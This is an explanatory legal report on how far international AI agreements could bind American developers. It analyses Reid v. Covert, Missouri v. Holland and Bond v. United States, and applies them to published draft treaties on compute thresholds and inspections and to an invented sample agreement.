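# Reid v. Covert and how far international AI agreements can bind American developers

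## What an international AI agreement would ask of American companies

International AI agreements are commitments between governments about how people may build, test and use AI systems. Most existing ones state principles or rest on voluntary pledges. Researchers and campaigners have drafted much stricter ones, which would cap the computing power used to build a model, send inspectors into data centres and restrict some research. Many of the affected companies are based in California, and none would be a party to the agreement. If the United States signs one, what must those companies do?

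Whether an international AI agreement gives an American company any duties depends on the kind of commitment the United States has made and on what the text requires. The Constitution also limits what such an agreement can do, because in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the US Supreme Court refused to let an agreement with a foreign country free the government from constitutional restraints.

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes that letter as its starting point.

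### Four kinds of commitment

In American usage, a treaty is an international agreement that the president makes with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, under Article II of the Constitution. International lawyers use the word for any binding agreement between states, so a document's title does not settle how the United States joined it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. For example, when the Senate consented to the Food Aid Convention 1999, it added that nothing in the convention required or authorised any action that the US Constitution prohibits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023).

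A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, is a binding international agreement that ordinary majorities of both houses of Congress approve. A sole executive agreement is also binding, but the president makes it on presidential authority alone, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. A non-binding arrangement is a political understanding between governments that creates no legal duty, though it may carry moral and political weight. Examples include the 2026 understandings between the United States and China on a channel for handling AI incidents and on human involvement in military AI decisions.

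More than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements rather than treaties, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. It is less clear whether a president could avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by taking an AI agreement to both houses of Congress instead. No court has held that executive agreements can always replace treaties, or specified which subjects require a treaty. The law professor John Yoo argued in 2001 that arms control requires one, while matters within Congress's listed powers, such as international commerce, do not. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, thought congressional-executive agreements, which both houses approve, were a complete alternative to treaties. An AI agreement would be hard to classify under Yoo's distinction, since it would restrict a commercial activity for reasons much like those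 behind arms control.

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, governs how a binding international agreement ranks in American law. It makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to follow them. The Constitution ranks highest. Federal statutes come next, level with self-executing treaty provisions, which are those that courts apply as law without a further statute. State law ranks last. Treaty provisions that are not self-executing bind the United States towards its partners, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes an implementing statute that turns the international obligation into duties for people and companies. Whether an executive agreement ranks with statutes depends on its nature.

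The ranking could matter in California, for example, which has its own law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. A federal statute that carried out an AI agreement would override any conflicting part of SB 53, while a non-binding arrangement would not override any of it.

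An American company usually has nothing new to do when the United States signs an international AI agreement. Most modern treaties do not bind the United States until the president ratifies them, and the company's duties change only when American law does.

### What the published drafts demand

The most detailed draft agreement in circulation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The draft reflects MIRI's belief that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later.

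Under the draft, the requirements on a developer, meaning a company or person that trains AI models in the United States, would depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. The draft sets compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which a run needs a report or a licence, or is prohibited. Monitoring begins at 10^22 operations. Above that level, an international technical body receives a report with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Its staff also get supervised access to the data, and what they look at is logged. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. During the run, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the findings alarm it.

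The draft bans training above 10^24 operations, except in special cases that the body authorises, such as narrow medical systems. It also bans post-training, or further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's training limit. Under the draft, no American developer could lawfully repeat a run of that size.

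The draft also covers hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and would require anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to move it into a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much, so the rule would apply to many people who are far from the frontier of AI development. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to close. Member states could also request short-notice "challenge inspections."

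The draft also restricts research on training spread across many sites, on more efficient AI chips, and on methods that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose systems or cut the computation they need. If the technical body prohibits a line of research, member states may not conduct it, assist it, share it or allow it on their territory. The body may test new models to update the thresholds, but it keeps the detailed results secret unless its head judges that releasing them would reduce the chance of human extinction.

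*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same training thresholds as MIRI's draft but opens membership to all states. Under MIRI's draft, a council of the United States and China acts by unanimous consent, so Washington can block a change it dislikes. The website's draft has a council of fifteen that decides most matters by majority, so American companies could face a tighter threshold that Washington opposed. Both drafts let the head of the technical body make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without the council's approval.

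The annotated treaty would also give each country 120 days to find its large clusters, consolidate them and hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to be reported before it started, and would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The annotated treaty describes this as reporting without approval, which is hard to accept because the agency could extend the 30 days as often as it liked and could deny the run if it did not get enough access to the data.

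Both drafts place these duties on governments. In the annotated treaty, each country agrees not to conduct training above the ceiling and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The text binds companies only through their governments. The drafters cite American precedents for applying treaty duties to companies through domestic law. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and Commerce Department regulations held American firms to the convention's terms. After ratification of the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances. For AI chips, the drafters suggest the government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

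Other proposals would require less of companies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the field and found suggested thresholds from 10^21 operations, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI. They recommend a threshold that would trigger audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. National AI safety institutes would conduct the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would first require companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power between, for example, AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, and no compute ceiling would be needed.

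In November 2026 the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly made the case for an agreement in two articles on the website Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say that governments can constrain AI development in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audit.

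Verification is a weak point for all of these plans. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, group the available methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and judge that they vary in maturity. The MIRI team concedes that its proposed agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American technological lead, would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and could leak sensitive information through verification. It imagines governments working up to the agreement in stages, beginning with a joint pledge against uses such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, moving on to voluntary disclosures, and only later negotiating binding limits. Under American law, that path would probably start with non-binding arrangements and reach a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement near the end.

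### The sample agreement

The drafts have many articles and differ from one another, so we will apply each legal rule to the following short agreement, which we invented for this report.

1. No one may carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations.
2. A developer must test each new model before release and publish the results.
3. International inspectors may enter data centres.
4. No one may publish research on an agreed list of subjects.
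5. An international body may change the threshold in clause 1, and foreign inspectors must approve large training runs.

Clause 1's limit of 10^26 operations is a hundred times higher than MIRI's ceiling. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on runs above the same threshold, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered models above it. Neither banned such runs. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, for its extra duties on general-purpose models.

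Clause 2 requires a company to disclose its test results, which the published drafts keep confidential, and clause 4 requires researchers to keep quiet. Clause 3 is milder than the proposals it is based on, because it lets inspectors in without making anyone move or surrender a chip. Clause 5 lets people who do not answer to the American government make decisions about an American company, and the government has no veto.

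### A training run under the sample agreement

A hypothetical developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. These are roughly H100s, which perform 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. At 2025 prices, the 20,000 chips would cost somewhat over $600 million. They average an assumed 40% of their rated capacity over the run because they sometimes wait for data, for one another and for repairs.

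- At full speed the cluster performs 20,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second.
- At 40% utilisation it performs 8 × 10^18.
- Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds.
- The run therefore uses 8 × 10^18 × 7,776,000, or about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is below 10^26, so the run is lawful under clause 1. At about 65% utilisation, however, the same chips would exceed the limit over the same 90 days. An inspector who counted only chips and days could not tell the two runs apart, and would need the developer's logs or some independent measurement.

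Whether a model is lawful also depends on what counts as the run. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover only the initial training or the later training too, and clause 1 does not settle the point. If the developer spent another 4 × 10^25 operations on post-training, bringing the total to about 1.02 × 10^26, the model would be lawful if only initial training counts, but unlawful if post-training counts too. The annotated treaty does address differences in number formats, counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

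At 40% utilisation, the same cluster would pass the various thresholds at very different times.

| Operations | What the threshold triggers | Time to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | Reports and monitoring in MIRI's draft | 21 minutes |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training in MIRI's draft | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training in MIRI's draft | 35 hours |
| 10^25 | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 14.5 days |
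| 10^26 | Reports under Biden's order; ban in the sample agreement | 145 days |

Clause 5 does not define a large run. If the international body adopted MIRI's figure of 10^22, the developer would need foreign inspectors to approve a project that clause 1 allows. The body could also change the ceiling during the run. If it lowered the ceiling to 10^25 in the first week, the run would exceed it on the fifteenth day, with 75 days of planned training left. The developer would then have to stop or breach the agreement's terms. Whether a breach also broke American law would depend on the legal force of the body's decision in the United States.

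## What Reid v. Covert decided

Reid v. Covert, which limits what an international agreement can do, concerned two American women who killed their husbands on military bases abroad. Clarice Covert lived at an airbase in England with her husband, an Air Force sergeant, and Dorothy Smith lived at a post in Japan with hers, an Army officer. Neither woman belonged to the armed forces, but military courts called courts-martial tried both for murder and sentenced them to life in prison. A commanding officer typically picks the members of a court-martial from among his subordinates. The Constitution requires a jury and a grand jury (a panel of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a charge) for serious federal crimes in the ordinary courts, but courts-martial use neither.

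The military's authority over the two women came from Article 2(11) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute on military law. The article covered "all persons serving with, employed by, or accompanying the armed forces" abroad, subject to any treaty or agreement. An executive agreement of July 1942 gave American military courts exclusive jurisdiction over crimes that American servicemen or their dependents committed in Britain. In return, the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to punish offences against British law. A February 1952 agreement with Japan had the same effect in every respect that mattered to the case.

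Covert's lawyers argued that she was insane when she killed her husband. In the Supreme Court's lead opinion (*United States Reports*, 1957), Justice Hugo Black noted considerable evidence that Smith was insane too. The highest military appeals court upheld Smith's conviction but reversed Covert's because of errors over the insanity defence. The Air Force proposed to court-martial Covert again in Washington. Smith's father and Covert then asked federal judges for writs of habeas corpus, which free people the government holds unlawfully. One judge ordered Covert's release from the District of Columbia jail, whose superintendent was the Reid in the case's name, but another refused to free Smith from a federal prison in West Virginia.

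### The 1956 ruling and its reversal

On June 11, 1956, the Supreme Court ruled for the government in both cases. Five justices joined the majority, three dissented, and Justice Felix Frankfurter reserved his opinion. The majority reasoned that the jury and grand jury guarantees did not protect Americans whom their government tried abroad for crimes committed there, so Congress could choose any reasonable procedure consistent with due process. It relied on *In re Ross* (1891), which had upheld a sailor's murder conviction by an American consular court in Japan, and on the Insular Cases, early twentieth-century rulings about newly acquired territories such as Puerto Rico.

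Justice John Marshall Harlan voted with the majority in 1956 but later changed his mind, as he described in a separate opinion in *Kinsella v. United States ex rel. Singleton* (1960). He wrote that the Court had decided the 1956 cases under the pressure of the last days of the term, and that over the summer he became convinced that the grounds for the decisions were untenable. He moved for a rehearing, and the four justices who had not joined the majority supported him.

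The Supreme Court heard the cases again in February 1957, after two members of the 1956 majority had retired. William Brennan, who replaced one of them, took part in the decision, but Charles Whittaker, who replaced the other, did not. On June 10, 1957, the Court withdrew its earlier opinions and ruled six to two for both women.

### Black's argument about agreements

Black discusses international agreements in about four pages of the ninety-page case, in response to a single argument. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers. The United States had promised Britain and Japan that its military courts would deal with these crimes, so the government's lawyers defended Article 2(11) as a necessary and proper way to keep that promise. Black replied that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" on any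 part of the government "which is free from the restraints of the Constitution."

Justice Black reasoned that the federal government gets all its power from the Constitution, so it must respect the Constitution's limits whenever it acts. That makes it hard to see how an agreement with Britain could give it more power.

Black also had to explain a difference in the wording of the Supremacy Clause. Federal statutes are supreme law if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, while treaties need only be made "under the Authority of the United States." That difference could suggest that a treaty may depart from the Constitution and still be supreme law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had raised that possibility in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), and the controversy over his remark apparently led Black to answer it, according to the annotated Constitution in Justia's *Constitutional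 Limitations on the Treaty Power*. Black explained that the drafters chose the treaty wording to keep earlier treaties in force, including the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War, which could not have been made "in pursuance" of a Constitution that did not yet exist. He found nothing in the drafting or ratification debates to suggest that they also meant to exempt treaties from the Constitution's prohibitions.

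The next step in the argument concerns Article V, under which two thirds of both houses of Congress usually propose an amendment and three quarters of the states ratify it. If a treaty could override a constitutional prohibition, the president and two thirds of the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution without the House of Representatives or the states. With an executive agreement, the president might not even need the Senate. It would then be hard to explain why the Constitution makes amendment so difficult. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because it does not depend on what the drafters meant by the Supremacy Clause.

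Black also relied on the equal rank of statutes and treaties. Under the Court's long-standing rule, the later one prevails when they conflict, so Congress can cancel a treaty's effect in American law by passing an ordinary statute. Because that statute must comply with the Constitution, Black wrote, it would be "completely anomalous" if the treaty did not have to.

Finally, Black cited older cases to argue that his conclusion was not new. In *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), for example, the Court had said that the treaty power does not extend to what the Constitution forbids.

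Even though the agreements could not authorise the trials, the Constitution itself might have, because it gives Congress the power to make rules for the "land and naval Forces." Black read those words to cover members of the armed forces but not their wives. The government therefore had no valid authority for either court-martial.

Black acknowledged that foreign commitments might one day require more than the Constitution permits, and said the remedy was to amend it. He noted that the states had taken less than two years on average to ratify each of the 22 amendments then in force, and that the Twenty-First, which ended Prohibition, had taken ten months. The average is now longer because the Twenty-Seventh took 202 years to ratify. Even ten months would be slow for an AI agreement, since the hypothetical developer described earlier could complete three of its 90-day training runs in that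 time.

### Who agreed with what

Only four of the eight participating justices signed Black's opinion.

| Justices | Vote | Main ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, Warren, Douglas, Brennan | For the women | The Constitution's protections apply in full to civilians whom the government tries abroad, whatever an agreement provides |
| Frankfurter | For the women | Courts-martial may not try civilian dependents in capital cases in peacetime |
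| Harlan | For the women | The same result as Frankfurter, with constitutional rights abroad depending on circumstances |
| Clark, Burton | For the government | The courts-martial were a reasonable use of Congress's power over the armed forces |
| Whittaker | Took no part | None |

Six justices agreed on the result, but only four agreed on the passage about international agreements. A *Michigan Law Review* note on the case, *Constitutional Law*, mistakenly refers to Black's group of four as the majority.

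Frankfurter confined himself to capital cases and weighed the military's need for courts-martial against the rights the women would lose. He thought the need was modest, partly because the Army's own figures showed that over seven years it had judged a general court-martial for murder advisable for only 13 civilians overseas. He was also not persuaded that relations with the host countries required military trials.

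Harlan first found that trying dependents by court-martial had a rational connection to Congress's power over the armed forces. He then concluded that the jury and grand jury guarantees nevertheless forbade such trials where the defendant's life was at stake. He left the question open for lesser crimes. He thought a constitutional guarantee need not apply overseas where it would be "impracticable and anomalous," and he found the government's evidence on minor offences impressive.

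Frankfurter and Harlan did not join Black's passage on agreements, but both accepted something close to its starting point. Frankfurter wrote that the Constitution both authorizes and restricts what the government does abroad. Harlan said that Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants, and he refused to justify the courts-martial by the country's inherent "sovereign powers" in foreign affairs.

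Justice Tom Clark's dissent does not contradict Black on agreements either. Clark thought the cases had nothing to do with the relationship between treaties and the Constitution. His concern was that American forces were stationed in 63 foreign countries, and he thought court-martial was the only workable way to discipline the families who lived with them. No justice argued that an agreement with Britain or Japan could override the Bill of Rights.

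### How binding the passage is

No opinion in *Reid* had majority support, so the leading opinion on the winning side is called a plurality opinion. To find the rule in such a case, lower courts apply the test from *Marks v. United States* (1977) and look to the justices who supported the judgment on the narrowest grounds. In *Reid* those were Frankfurter and Harlan, and the rule is that a court-martial may not try a civilian dependent for a capital crime in peacetime. Harlan wrote in *Singleton* that this was the only issue the 1957 decision had settled.

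Strictly speaking, then, *Reid* alone does not oblige a lower court to accept Black's sentence about agreements, which had only four votes. In practice the sentence carries much more weight than that, in part because a majority of the Court quoted it with approval in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a free-speech case. The outcome of *Reid* also supports the sentence. Both agreements provided for military trials and the government relied on them, but six justices ruled against the government. Frankfurter and Harlan did not say why the agreements made no difference, but their votes are hard to explain if an agreement could give the government authority it otherwise lacked.

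The Court appears never to have held a treaty unconstitutional, according to Justia's annotations. On whether the Bill of Rights limits treaties, the annotators write "No doubt this is true" but add that no case holds this, and they cite *Reid* only for comparison. A court that struck down part of an AI treaty under the Bill of Rights would therefore be applying a principle that the justices have often stated but rarely had to enforce.

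### The 1960 cases

Within three years, the Court faced the question Harlan had left open about lesser crimes. Joanna Dial lived in government housing at Baumholder, Germany, with her husband, a soldier, and their three children. After one of the children died, the Army charged both parents with unpremeditated murder. They offered to plead guilty to involuntary manslaughter, which was not a capital crime. The Army accepted, and a court-martial gave each of them the maximum sentence. Dial's mother petitioned for her release in the case that became *Singleton*.

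The Court ruled for Dial on January 18, 1960. Clark, who had dissented in *Reid*, wrote the majority opinion. He had argued in 1957 that the Constitution draws no distinction between capital and noncapital crimes, and he now used the same point to reach the opposite result. Congress's power covers the "land and naval Forces," so jurisdiction depends on whether the defendant belongs to them, and a soldier's wife no more belongs to them when charged with manslaughter than when charged with murder. Clark added that a line between capital and lesser crimes would let the military deny a civilian a jury trial by reducing the charge.

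Two companion cases, decided the same day, involved civilians who worked for the armed forces overseas. *Grisham v. Hagan* (1960) held that a civilian employee could not be court-martialed on a capital charge, and *McElroy v. Guagliardo* (1960) extended that rule to noncapital charges. Harlan and Frankfurter agreed with the result in *Grisham* but dissented in the noncapital cases, where Harlan complained that his colleagues were reading *Reid* as if Black's view had won a majority.

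Since 1960, the rule against peacetime courts-martial for these civilians has rested on majority opinions. Courts still rely on it. Go Syfert's list of later citations, *Grisham v. Hagan*, includes a 2023 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

The 1960 majority in *Singleton* did not discuss Black's argument about agreements, but the case bears on it because everyone accepted that an agreement with the host country covered the trial. The government also told the justices that it had made such agreements with many countries and was using courts-martial under them. The Court still held the trial unconstitutional, and Clark observed that the government had pointed to no disruption in relations with those countries since *Reid*.

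### Two misreadings

Black wrote that an international agreement cannot give the government power that is free from the Constitution's restraints. People sometimes shorten this to the claim that an agreement cannot give the government any new power, but Black left room for agreements that add to federal power within those restraints. He said his position did not conflict with *Missouri v. Holland*, in which the Court upheld a federal law that carried out a treaty on migratory birds.

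The difference matters for clause 1 of the sample agreement, the ban on very large training runs. On the shortened reading, a developer could say that the agreement adds nothing to Congress's authority, and *Reid* would settle the matter. On the correct reading, the developer has to identify a restraint that the ban violates, such as a rule in the Bill of Rights, and *Reid* does not supply one. If the developer identified one, Black's passage would prevent the government from answering that the agreement excuses the violation.

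*Reid* also covers executive agreements, so a president could not avoid its rule by signing one instead of a treaty. The agreements with Britain and Japan were executive agreements, although the Japanese one carried out a 1951 security treaty. Black wrote in a footnote that an executive agreement cannot have "greater stature than a treaty." If anything, his statement about treaties goes beyond the facts of the case. The same limits would apply to a congressional-executive agreement, since his sentence applies to Congress by name.

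### What carries over to a company at home

A developer in California is better placed than Clarice Covert in one obvious respect, because the developer is inside the United States. The hard question in *Reid* was whether the jury guarantees protected an American overseas. Black and Harlan disagreed about how far they did, and the 1956 majority thought they did not. Nobody disputed that the guarantees apply within the country, and the Court had said so even in *Ross*. Black thought it "inconceivable" that the military could have tried either woman as a member of the armed forces had she been living on a base at home. Harlan's exception for impracticable guarantees was about foreign places, so it gives the government little help against a company in San Francisco.

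*Reid* was also about criminal procedure, and it would apply most directly if the government used an AI agreement to avoid an ordinary trial. Suppose Congress carried out clause 1 by making an oversized training run a serious crime, and had a panel of military officers try the engineers responsible. The government could not justify denying them a jury by showing that the other member states had insisted on a quick military trial. The 1960 cases matter because the engineers would presumably face prison rather than execution, a distinction the government could not rely on after *Singleton*.

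The clauses in the sample agreement raise restraints other than trial rights. A company might object to clause 3 as an unreasonable search, or to clause 4 as a ban on speech. Black's passage is not limited to trial rights, since he wrote about the Constitution's restraints in general. But these restraints work differently from the right to a jury. A defendant either had a jury or did not, but the reasonableness of a search depends partly on the reasons for it, and an international agreement could be among them. Under *Reid*, the government cannot use the agreement to remove a restraint, but the decision leaves open how much weight the agreement carries when a judge decides whether the government has complied with that restraint.

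In 1957 the government argued that the tensions of the time justified military trials on overseas bases even without active fighting nearby, and Black's group rejected the argument. Lawyers defending an agreement like MIRI's could cite the danger of superhuman AI as a strong reason for a particular inspection or limit, but they would have much more trouble using it to set aside a constitutional rule.

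A company's legal status also matters. Black wrote about citizens, and corporations have only some of the constitutional rights that people have. They can claim freedom of speech and compensation for property the government takes, for instance, but not the privilege against self-incrimination.

Finally, *Reid* restrains only the American government. Black noted that a country generally has full criminal jurisdiction over Americans who break its laws on its territory. In *Wilson v. Girard*, decided a month after *Reid*, the Court let the United States hand an American soldier over to Japan for trial. If an American developer trained a model in a Japanese data centre, Japan could enforce clause 1 under Japanese law, and the developer could not rely on *Reid* to stop it.

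## Restraints and grants of power

*Reid* dealt with restraints, the constitutional rules that forbid the government to act in certain ways even where it has power over the subject. Congress also needs a grant of power, a provision that authorizes it to act. The Constitution lists Congress's powers, such as regulating commerce among the states, and the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not delegate. A federal ban on large training runs could therefore fail because it violated a restraint or because no grant covered it. A treaty cannot remove a restraint, but it can sometimes give Congress power it would otherwise lack, as the Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which upheld a law protecting migratory birds.

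### The bird treaty

In 1913 Congress passed an act to protect migratory birds, and two federal district courts held it unconstitutional. They accepted the argument that each state owned the wild birds within its borders and that Congress had no power to displace the state's control. In August 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Great Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations. The treaty described the birds as valuable for food and for destroying insects, but in danger of extermination. It set seasons when nobody could hunt them, and each government promised to propose the necessary laws. In July 1918 Congress passed a second act, which banned killing, capturing or selling the listed birds except under federal regulations.

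Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new act. Its lawyers warned that if a treaty could reach matters reserved to the states, the president and the Senate could force a state to accept the sale of opium, or hand the state to a foreign power. The government's lawyers replied that the Constitution forbids the states to make treaties, so if the national government could not make this one, nobody could. They also argued that even without the treaty, Congress could protect the birds under its powers over interstate commerce and federal property.

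The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) upheld the act by seven votes to two without needing the fallback. Justice Holmes reasoned that the Tenth Amendment reserves only the powers that the Constitution does not delegate, and Article II expressly delegates the power to make treaties. If a treaty is valid, he wrote, an act that carries it out is also valid as a necessary and proper means of executing the government's powers. The fate of the 1913 act therefore did not matter, because the limits on what Congress can do alone do not determine what a treaty can do. Holmes thought it obvious that some matters "of the sharpest exigency for the national well being" might need a treaty followed by a statute.

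Holmes accepted that the treaty power has limits, but he did not say what they are. He observed that the bird treaty violated no express prohibition, and he declined to find an implied one in "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment." He also relied on the fact that the birds crossed borders, so no single state or country could protect them.

Black used the point about express prohibitions to reconcile *Holland* with his opinion in *Reid*. He noted that the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific provision of the Constitution. Where the United States can validly make a treaty, the states and the people have already delegated the power, so the Tenth Amendment does not prevent it. According to a Marquette Law School commentary, for example, Congress probably could not abolish the states' death penalty by ordinary statute, but the president and the Senate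 could make a treaty abolishing it, and Congress could then pass the implementing law.

Holmes based his argument in *Holland* on the Article II treaty power, so the form of an AI agreement matters. A congressional-executive agreement rests mainly on powers that Congress already has. A president who chose that route to avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote would probably give up whatever extra authority *Holland* provides.

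### The Bricker Amendment

*Holland* became a political issue in the early 1950s, when the United Nations was drafting human rights treaties. In 1950 a California appeals court relied on the UN Charter to strike down a state law that kept Japanese immigrants from owning land. The state's supreme court rejected that reasoning two years later, though it struck down the law on other grounds. Critics feared that treaties would override other state laws, including those on racial segregation.

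Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment. Its best-known version would have denied effect to any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution and let a treaty become domestic law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. The second rule would have overturned *Holland*. President Eisenhower opposed the amendment because he thought it would cripple American foreign policy. In February 1954 the Senate voted down Bricker's version, and then a milder substitute by Senator Walter George failed 60 to 31, one vote short of the required two thirds.

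Three years later, Black's opinion in *Reid* gave Bricker's supporters most of what they had wanted from the first rule. They never got the second, and the Supreme Court did not seriously consider it again for sixty years.

### Carol Anne Bond and the chemical weapons statute

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her close friend's child. She took an arsenic-based compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought another toxic chemical online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed them almost every time, and her only injury was a minor thumb burn that she treated with water. Postal inspectors put cameras around the house and filmed Bond.

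Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon under the 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute covers almost any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless someone uses it for a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. She argued that Congress had no power to punish such a local assault. The prosecutors had told the trial court that they were not relying on the commerce power, so the government had to defend the statute as a means of carrying out a treaty.

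*Bond v. United States* (2014) reversed Bond's conviction unanimously, but the justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, did not decide whether *Holland* was right. He relied on the rule that, because the states deal with most local crime, courts do not assume Congress meant to intrude unless it clearly said so. The Supreme Court found no clear indication that the 1998 statute covered what Roberts called an "unremarkable local offense." He reasoned that ordinary speakers would not call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon, and that the government's reading would turn a law about war and terrorism into a general federal law against poisoning.

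Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond, so they had to reach the constitutional question, on which they gave different answers. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes Scalia's complaint that the majority "reasons backwards" by treating the law's disruptive effect on the states as proof that its words were unclear.

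Scalia, joined by Thomas, would have rejected Holmes's sentence about implementing statutes. Congress may pass laws that are necessary and proper for carrying out the power "to make Treaties." Scalia read this to cover help with making treaties, such as paying for negotiators, but not laws that carry out a treaty already made. For those, Congress would need one of its other powers. Otherwise, he argued, Congress could revive a gun law that the Court had struck down by having the president make a treaty with Latvia about guns near schools.

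Thomas would have limited the treaties themselves to matters of international intercourse, excluding purely domestic regulation. Scalia joined his opinion, and Alito joined most of it. Alito wrote separately that stopping the spread of chemical weapons is a proper subject for a treaty, but that a treaty could not oblige the United States to make Bond's conduct a crime.

AI training looks more like making chemical weapons than like Bond's spreading chemicals on a mailbox. Advocates of an agreement argue that a dangerous model trained anywhere would threaten everyone, which is clearly a claim of international concern. A treaty limited to runs of more than 10^26 operations would probably satisfy Justice Alito and have a good chance of satisfying Justice Thomas. Clause 2 of the sample agreement is more open to challenge because it applies to every new model, however small. If Congress copied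 its wording into a statute, a court that followed *Bond* might read "developer" to exclude a teenager's school project. Congress could prevent that by setting a threshold or explicitly covering small models. *Bond Court's Institutional Truce* says the decision leaves Congress free to legislate explicitly, though it calls using that power for purely local conduct "foolish and unlikely."

### The dispute over Holland

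Curtis Bradley, a law professor, made the leading argument against *Holland* in 1998. He argued that the founders expected treaties to deal with matters between nations, whereas modern treaties also regulate how a government treats its own people. If a treaty can now cover almost any subject, an unlimited treaty power gives the federal government unlimited power. Bradley would therefore subject treaties to the same limits that protect the states from ordinary federal statutes.

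Scalia adopted the narrower argument that Nicholas Rosenkranz made in 2005. Rosenkranz was willing to suppose that a treaty might go beyond Congress's listed powers, but he denied that it could enlarge them. Like Black in *Reid*, he relied on the difficulty of amending the Constitution. He also pointed out that a statute resting only on a treaty would lose its basis when the treaty ended, even if Congress wanted to keep the statute.

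On the other side, David Golove argued in 2000 that the treaty power is a separate grant, and that both the founding debates and two centuries of practice support Holmes. Under the Articles of Confederation, the states had often ignored the peace treaty with Britain, and the drafters of the Constitution wanted a national government that could keep its promises. Golove and others also think politics limits the treaty power, since a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate and a foreign partner. In support of *Holland*, Louis Henkin wrote that an early version of the Necessary and Proper Clause had mentioned enforcing treaties, and that the drafters removed the words as superfluous. Rosenkranz checked the records and found that the words came from the clause on calling out the militia. He appears to be right, which removes good evidence for Henkin's side but doesn't prove that Rosenkranz's side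 is correct.

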